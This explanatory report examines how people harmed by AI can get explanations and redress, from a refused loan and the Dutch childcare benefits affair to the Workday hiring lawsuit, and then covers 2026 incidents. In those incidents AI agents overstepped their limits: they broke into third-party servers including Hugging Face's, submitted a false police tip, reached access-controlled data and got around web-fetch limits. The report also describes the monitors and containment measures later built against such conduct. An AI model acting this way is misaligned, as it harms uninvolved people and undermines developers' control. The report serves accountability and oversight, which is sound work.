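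The experiment supports the argument for looking at patterns in stated reasons across many decisions. If a supplier updates a bank's model and its stated reasons change noticeably across a thousand refusals, an auditor learns that something has changed and where to start looking. The argument is much weaker for a single refusal, and the finding about instructions weakens it further. A bank could tell its model never to mention an applicant's neighbourhood, and the stated reasons would then look better even though the model treated applicants the same way. An auditor who relies on stated reasons therefore needs to see the instructions as well.

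An investigator can test a model's stated reason by changing the facts. If the stated reason is the applicant's missed payments, the investigator can run the application 100 times with them and 100 times without, because the output may vary from run to run. If the model rejects the application in 97 runs with the missed payments and 96 without, the missed payments didn't decide the outcome. This test again uses the counterfactual method, and it doesn't rely on anything the model writes about itself.

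Interpretability researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from full explanations of neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations on its systems, but the team doesn't yet consider the translations reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator might therefore use them to find leads, but they are a weak basis for telling an applicant why a bank refused her. Producing them also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model from a supplier may not have.

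### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

People who understand how a model works can still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting what the model would do. But participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This complicates Rudin's proposal, because it suggests that making a model readable isn't enough to make people watch for its errors.

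An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People were more likely to accept the system's recommendations, right or wrong, when they came with explanations. A loan officer reviewing a refusal could react the same way to a tidy list of reasons.

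Explanations are more useful when they make the AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept its mistakes when a maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the suggested route much easier to check.

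The participants in these experiments were helping to make a decision, not contesting one about themselves, so the results provide little evidence about whether an applicant could persuade a bank to reopen her case. Unlike the participants, she already knows whether she missed any payments. A letter that lists two missed payments with their dates lets her spot the error in seconds. If the letter states only that her payment history contributed −3, she has to find out what that means before she can dispute it.

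## What remedies follow when something has gone wrong?

Once the refused loan applicant has spotted the wrong debts in her file, she may want the bank to correct the data, take the decision again, or pay for what the refusal cost her. Each remedy requires evidence that the bank or its suppliers usually hold. Tens of thousands of Dutch families had the same difficulty after their tax authority stopped their childcare benefits, and the government is still compensating them.

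### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the exact amount later. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated it. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Employees checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, knowing they were under suspicion but unable to see what had raised their scores.

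The model was only one cause of what followed. Special teams investigated whole childcare agencies for fraud and stopped payments to their customers. Officials also read the law as requiring full repayment for small faults, such as a missing signature, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have prevented these practices.

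The tax authority often didn't tell families what they had done wrong. Some parents who asked for their files received pages with most of the text blacked out. Families could complain to the National Ombudsman, who in 2017 recommended compensation for about 230 families but had no power to order it. The court had that power, but for years it agreed with the tax authority.

Outsiders had to establish the facts. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, fought the first cases, and from 2018 journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws worked alongside two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, to get documents released. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, had warned in 2017 that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. A parliamentary inquiry that December blamed officials, ministers,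 parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned a month later.

The fines were small, and the state paid both to itself, so they can hardly have been much of a penalty. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully keeping and using data on nationality. The tax authority still had the dual nationality of 1.4 million people on file in 2018, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023) records a second fine, of €3.7 million, in April 2022 over a database of fraud signals about at least 244,000 people. The regulator was still pressing the tax authority in August 2025, when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged it to plan a legal check of its automated selection tools.

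### How far compensation has come

The compensation budget is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is nearly 2,000 times the two fines combined.

By the end of 2025 the government had assessed all 69,000-plus applications, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 60% of the parents it recognised as victims received the minimum of €30,000, and the average payment was about €40,400, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the senate. At that average, the total of just over €1.7 billion implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. The state also cancelled or paid off most of their debts.

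Many parents also lost a home, a job or their health, and compensation for these further losses is much slower. Palmen, the former legal adviser, is now the junior minister in charge of redress. She wrote to parliament in July that more than 20,000 parents had claimed for such losses and that she expected about 26,000 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). The committee that originally handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years.

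Parents can now use a government website or a foundation called SGH, which listens to their story and calculates the damage. Four in five choose SGH, although it takes about three months and the website can make an offer in about one. SGH completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). It had about 7,250 claims in hand in July, which would take two years at its present speed. The government will probably miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027, and each year of delay costs about €200 million, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported.

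Missing records have complicated the process for both sides. The government recognised some parents as victims partly because it couldn't prove that the tax authority had written to them before stopping their benefit. The newspaper *NRC* reported in June that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen rejected this, because the existing mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered. She has also refused to reopen settled cases. It seems fair that the authority bears the risk of its own missing records, since parents could not have kept them. But parents who want an individual calculation of further losses bear the risk themselves, because they have to make it plausible that losing the benefit caused them, for example, to lose their house, perhaps ten years ago.

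### What each remedy requires

The loan applicant's case is much simpler, but the evidence she needs still depends on what she asks for.

| Remedy | What somebody has to show | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting data | That the debts belong to another woman | The bank's refusal still stands |
| Human review | Enough to make a reviewer look again, with access to the inputs | The reviewer may simply confirm the refusal |
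| Reversing the decision | That the right data would have produced an approval under the rules in force that day | Any loss in the meantime |
| Compensation | A breach or defect, a loss, and a link between them | Other applicants' cases |
| A fine | That the bank broke a rule, often across many cases | The applicant receives nothing |
| Withdrawing a system or deleting a model | That the system is unlawful or unsafe, or that its maker misused data to build it | Past decisions stay as they are |

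Correction is the easiest of these remedies to obtain because the applicant can prove who she is. Reversal also requires the old version of the model, which the supplier may have replaced.

A company can comply with an order to delete data and the algorithms built from it only if it knows which data went into which model. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that facial recognition at Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The order protects future customers, but by itself does nothing for those whom staff have already followed around a shop.

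### How often do human reviewers change the outcome?

Employees who routinely sign off automated decisions may rarely change them. From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained from the government. At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors signed off more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, ProPublica reported. Cigna disputed this account of how its system worked.

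In 2023, private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, according to KFF, a health research organisation. That comes to about 306,000 reversals, or nearly 10% of all refusals. The figures don't separate automated refusals from human ones, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

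None of these numbers measures how often the original decisions were wrong. If a reviewer changes only 0.58% of results, the reviewer may be careless, or the software may be right in nearly all cases. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, and they often bring new documents. An organisation could learn more by adding known errors to its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. It should also include some correct results, because reviewers can do harm by overriding a good system.

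Colorado's new law on automated decisions shows how narrow a right to human review can be. A company must provide "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision only where it is commercially reasonable, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An employer that uses software because it can't afford to read 100,000 CVs might argue that it can't afford to review its rejections either. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. A rejected applicant might be satisfied with a proper review within those 60 days, but she would first have to persuade the attorney general to take up her case.

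### The problem of proof

Suppose the loan applicant borrowed €10,000 elsewhere for three years, at 14% interest instead of the 8% her bank would have charged. The refusal cost her about €1,000. Under the EU's data protection law, she can claim this from the bank if the bank broke that law. The bank then has to prove it was not responsible. But she must prove the breach, her loss and the connection between them, and a lawyer may charge more than €1,000 to do it.

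The revised EU Product Liability Directive makes proof easier for some people harmed by AI. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Claimants will rely on those national laws, so residents of any country that misses the deadline will have to wait for the new rules.

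Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a diabetic woman five times her usual dose, and she ends up in hospital. A claim against the manufacturer would go like this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her prescription and the hospital's blood tests.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form.
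3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It does the same if the pump broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If the pump was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

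The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A manufacturer that never kept a log has none to disclose, so the directive's preamble treats a product that lacks legally required logging as breaking a safety rule. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's logging duties (until August 2028 for medical devices), so for now this will help only where another law requires a log.

The directive would not help the loan applicant, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not a refused loan or discrimination on its own. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw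 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The disclosure order would have been useful to the applicant, but even under that proposal she would generally have had to prove the bank's fault and her loss.

### Mobley v. Workday

When individual losses are small or hard to prove, people can sue together. The lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software, has shown that people can bring such a suit against a company that sells an AI tool, but that getting evidence from the company is difficult.

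Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin cited such night-time rejections as a reason to infer that software had made the decision. She ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In June 2026, she let most of the claims under California law proceed, including those of people who live outside the state. In July, she refused Workday an early appeal on a separate question about age discrimination.

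The applicants have had less success in getting records. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a magistrate judge's order of 29 May 2026. The judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also didn't have to hand over its customers' data on applicants, because it had no legal right to demand that data from the customers. Some of those customers had told the applicants to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce official filings on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

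Maatman and colleagues, who write for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. This is sensible advice for a client, but it could defeat much of the purpose of testing. A company could learn that its tool discriminates, keep selling it, and use legal privilege to withhold the results from the people the tool rejected. Privilege is harder to claim for tests that a company runs to satisfy a regulator, which is an argument for making bias tests compulsory.

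Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. The applicants reported the same mix of rejection and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it.

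The comparison between employers is fair, since a rejection doesn't show that software was responsible. But an applicant can't see which features an employer has switched on; only those she is suing and their customers can. More than three years after Mobley first sued, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### Can it be nobody's fault?

Some philosophers think AI creates cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias gave the classic version of this argument in 2004, calling the problem a *responsibility gap*. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A learning system develops its own rules from data, so neither its developer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, and the system itself can't take responsibility.

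Critics reply that society can assign duties before anything goes wrong. The bank can't predict which applicants its model will wrongly refuse, but it can be certain there will be some. It can therefore have a duty to compare dates of birth before using a credit file, and it is at fault if it doesn't, whoever the victim turns out to be. The law can also make a company pay without finding it at fault, as product liability does.

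Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the knowledge of the employers who use it. If only employers could be liable, she concluded, apparently nobody would answer for intentional discrimination. She avoided that result by reading "agent" in the existing law to include the vendor. Colorado's new law similarly divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and it voids contract terms that would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other party.

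The critics seem right about duties and compensation, though this may not satisfy someone who wants a culprit. In the Dutch affair, prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and the prime minister who had resigned also led the next government. This was the much older problem of many hands, where too many people contribute to a harm for any one of them to be held responsible, and it had little to do with unpredictable software.

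### The Joint Committee's report

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found many of the same weaknesses in Britain. After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, the committee concluded that opaque systems make it hard to identify what caused a harm, and that people often don't know AI was involved. Legal liability is uncertain, and gaps between regulators leave some people with no redress at all. The committee also thought developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm.

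It recommended a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions. It also recommended placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In the loan case, that could be the bank, the supplier, or the credit bureau that matched the wrong file, depending on the fault, so the applicant would still need someone to work out which one was responsible.

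Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, argue that preventive rules also need effective ways for individuals to challenge and put right the harm that still occurs. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposed reversing the burden of proof in cases of algorithmic discrimination. British equality law already shifts the burden to the defendant, but only after the claimant has produced facts that suggest discrimination, and an applicant who has seen only a rejection email may have none. Under a full reversal, a company in Workday's position would have a reason to show the court its bias tests. It would also have to defend itself against weak claims, which could be expensive for a small employer.

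The government has not committed to any of the committee's recommendations. Its deadline to respond has passed, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, and the campaign group has joined others in writing to the prime minister to complain.

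## How are the makers of general-purpose models and agents called to account after an incident?

Someone harmed by a general-purpose model, which does many kinds of task for many customers, may not know that AI was involved or whose it was, whereas a refused loan applicant has a letter naming the bank. In 2026 several such models acted on third parties' websites and servers while their developers were testing or using them. The developers mostly investigated themselves, and the official inquiries have not yet produced findings.

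### What is different about these cases

A bank's scoring model makes one type of decision about that bank's applicants, while a general-purpose model may run inside thousands of companies' products. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, and 5,000 companies each give it 2,000 tasks a month. Each company would see the problem about once every four years and probably dismiss it as a fluke. Across all the companies it would happen 100 times a month, but only the developer could notice the pattern, and only if it keeps records and its contracts allow it to look at them.

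An agent also takes long chains of actions, which can affect people who have no connection with the developer or deployer. If an agent breaks into a company's server, the legal rights to an explanation don't help the company, because nobody has made a decision about it.

The victim's records may show what arrived at its server, but not who sent it or why. That information is in the *transcript*, the developer's log of what the model received, wrote and did.

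### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about killings. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's account and press reports.

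Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. The company had been reviewing transcripts since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and then adding other runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the reviewers looked first for incidents as serious as several break-ins Anthropic had already reported, then for lesser ones.

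Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October (8 October by its own account). ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had not known about the tip but then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so a legal deadline that runs from discovery would have affected only those nine days.

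Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four categories of behaviour: running commands on other people's servers, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a fee or access control, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

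Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. When Anthropic tested the monitoring on the cases in the report, it blocked all of them. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the monitoring would handle cases that nobody has found yet. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic had by 31 August also deployed a classifier to stop models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access. The classifier would probably not have stopped the tip, because the model was supposed to be online.

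Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". This seems fair for the tip, though it was the police website's spam filter that stopped it. Outsiders can't judge the overall scale because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic didn't say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed, or in what share of runs these behaviours appeared. In Bovens's terms, the police could pass judgement on Anthropic, but they had little power to question it and could not themselves penalise it for the delay.

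### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the OpenAI case, the victim found out first. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, suffered an intrusion over the weekend of 11 July. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

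The agent belonged to OpenAI, which took ten days to tell Hugging Face and publicly identified its models on 21 July. During those ten days, Hugging Face had records of thousands of automated actions from an unidentified source, and only OpenAI had its own agents' records. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have learned whose agents they were.

OpenAI's records also contained earlier signs of trouble. Its technical report on the incident describes agents communicating in unexpected ways through a piece of internal software in May, then compromising that software and causing an outage in early July. Somebody presumably noticed the outage, though its cause may not have been obvious at the time. The intrusion itself involved two models, and an unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible.

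The first public accounts needed additions and corrections. By 29 July, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had affected other services. It did not name them but promised to notify them directly. The test had also brought suspicion on Modal, a cloud company that had nothing to do with it but was mentioned in Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face had to clarify that Modal had not been hacked. The agent had used an unsecured system belonging to one of Modal's customers.

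Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. American hacking law generally requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally, so the report to law enforcement may not result in a prosecution.

OpenAI has since reported, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But another research model had gained limited internet access in September, so any changes OpenAI made over the summer were not enough to prevent this.

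### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC, which made Rite Aid delete its facial recognition algorithms, is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later the FTC demanded documents about recent safety incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations.

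These *civil investigative demands* are orders to hand over documents, answer questions or testify before any lawsuit begins. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel one. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce the demand. The FTC has far more power than the Philadelphia police or Hugging Face had, because it can ask for the transcripts themselves and for what managers wrote about them.

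The FTC has no specific law on AI incidents, so it is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It is therefore interested in marketing. If a company told customers that it closely monitors its agents, the FTC can compare that claim with how long the company took to notice what its agents had done. The power is less suited to cases where the people harmed weren't customers. Philadelphia's police didn't buy anything from Anthropic or rely on its advertising, and the FTC would have to show that consumers suffered or were misled. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general rule, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks the order.

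The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October, and people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The FTC has not publicly accused Anthropic of breaking the law.

### The European Commission's inquiries

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models, and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion.

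The European Commission can now demand documents, test models and request access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can also question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026), and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations. That channel could matter a great deal when only the developer has the evidence. But the unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office. Even combined, that is a small team to investigate companies that produce hundreds of millions of transcripts.

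The European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By mid-October the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

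Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents at all. It doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI could argue that this excludes a research model it never released. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but it's unclear whether that includes a test in which an agent was meant to stay inside a simulation and got into another company's servers. The agent was certainly in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, which suggests that it has to be planned.

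The Commission seems to have the better argument about the law's purpose, since strangers need protection from an escaped test as much as from a released product, but it may still lose on the wording. The exclusion is harder to apply to Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale when it sent the tip. However, these duties mainly address large-scale risks, and a single false tip is not that kind of risk.

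### Duties to report serious incidents

Anthropic published its October report voluntarily. California, New York and the EU require some reports, but only for incidents above a high threshold.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of similar models | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
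| What they must report | Theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Largely the same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
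| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

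The false tip falls below all of these thresholds, because nobody was hurt and the police never acted on it. The Hugging Face intrusion probably falls below California's too. It caused no death or injury, and California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer can meet California's threshold, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely.

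Under the European code, the intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days to report it start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the deadline depends on when OpenAI first connected its agents with the attack. A company that monitors its agents badly will discover incidents later, and so has more time after each incident to report it. Regulators could reduce this problem by also setting a minimum standard for monitoring, or by asking companies to state in every report when they could first have known.

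None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim. Other laws sometimes do, for example when personal data leaks, but no data leaked in Philadelphia. A rule requiring developers to promptly notify anyone whose systems their agents have entered or misused would add little burden, and both companies say they already do this.

### Audits required by new state laws

Incident reports depend on the developer noticing the incident. Three American states passed laws in 2026 that would have outsiders check developers more regularly, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

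Illinois went furthest with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to have an independent audit every year. The act regulates what auditors may see, how long developers must keep the results, and what developers must publish. Developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it annually, so auditors can compare a company's conduct with its written plan. Developers must issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model.

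Two California measures deal with AI auditors. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for *independent verification organisations*, which would do the auditing. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or performing an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a legislative commission to study auditor licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

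Illinois requires audits before auditors have agreed on standards. California is preparing standards and a registry but does not, in these two laws, require any frontier developer to buy an audit. An Illinois auditor might use California's standards once they exist. Until then, auditors may mainly check a developer against its own plan, and a developer can pass more easily by promising less in that plan.

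Even so, the Illinois law avoids some of the mistakes of New York City's law on hiring software. Very few companies train frontier models, so the state can easily see who has not filed an audit, and the law sets rules on auditors' access from the start. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that contributed to the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones, compares these auditors to accountancy firms, which risk their reputation whenever they approve a company's books. Its example, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, but that risk had not stopped the firm from approving them.

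An annual audit is also a poor way to find a single incident. An auditor who visited Anthropic in June 2026 would have found no false tip, and one who visited the following June would find it only if the transcript still existed and someone knew to look. Audits are better suited to checking whether the company has a working system for finding incidents.

### How much assurance does an audit give?

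"Independently audited" can mean that an outsider read some documents for a week or worked inside the company for a year. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* to distinguish between such audits. AVERI is a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access to non-public information. AVERI considers this roughly the best that outsiders do today. At level 2, they have more time, see more internal information and talk to staff, so they can assess the company as well as its models. Level 3 is closer to continuous auditing over years, with much deeper access. Level 4 is meant to work even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditor, so that rival governments could rely on it in a treaty. AVERI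 recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The higher levels need methods that don't fully exist yet.

The levels would make it harder for a company to pass off a brief review as a thorough one. In July, a level 1 auditor testing Claude Haiku 4.5 would almost certainly have missed the tip. A level 2 auditor could have asked how Anthropic checks what its models do on live websites, and might have learned that nobody was reviewing those runs promptly. Only continuous access to transcripts would give an outsider a good chance of finding the tip itself. However, AVERI's scheme describes how much confidence an audit justifies and does not set the standard a company has to meet, so a level 4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a company has bad practices.

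### Should developers investigate themselves?

Developers have a large practical advantage as investigators because they can search their own records at enormous scale. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins to real systems. After finding a fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. No outside body could have reviewed them by hand, since at one minute each the work would have taken about 153,000 hours, or roughly 90 years for one employee.

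Anthropic found the fourth break-in, which dated from January, partly because it was preparing to share material with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. While assembling that material in August, staff noticed that the first scan had missed a set of transcripts. The search also relied on Anthropic's own model to judge the behaviour of related models, and similar models could miss the same things. An outside investigator could test for this with little effort by having another developer's model, or people, review a random sample.

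A developer also decides what to look for, what counts as serious and what to publish. Even an honest developer may classify a borderline case as minor when regulators are preparing to question its executives. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure in October but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Stosz now works at Transluce, an AI oversight lab that would benefit from more such verification, but his argument is still sound.

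Outside testers have already found incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in August that two models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what the models had left behind and notify the users the models had contacted. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report, so readers could compare two accounts of the same events.

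However, AISI was not neutral, because it was also investigating its own decision to give the models internet access. Giving models this access was its normal practice at the time, but no longer is.

Some people therefore want AI incidents investigated by a body that doesn't build, test or regulate AI, modelled on those that investigate air accidents. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. The American model, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), takes control of the evidence when a plane crashes and invites the manufacturer and airline to contribute technical staff, but not lawyers. It publishes the probable cause and makes recommendations. It can't fine anyone, and its conclusions about the cause can't be used in lawsuits for damages, so companies and their employees are more willing to talk.

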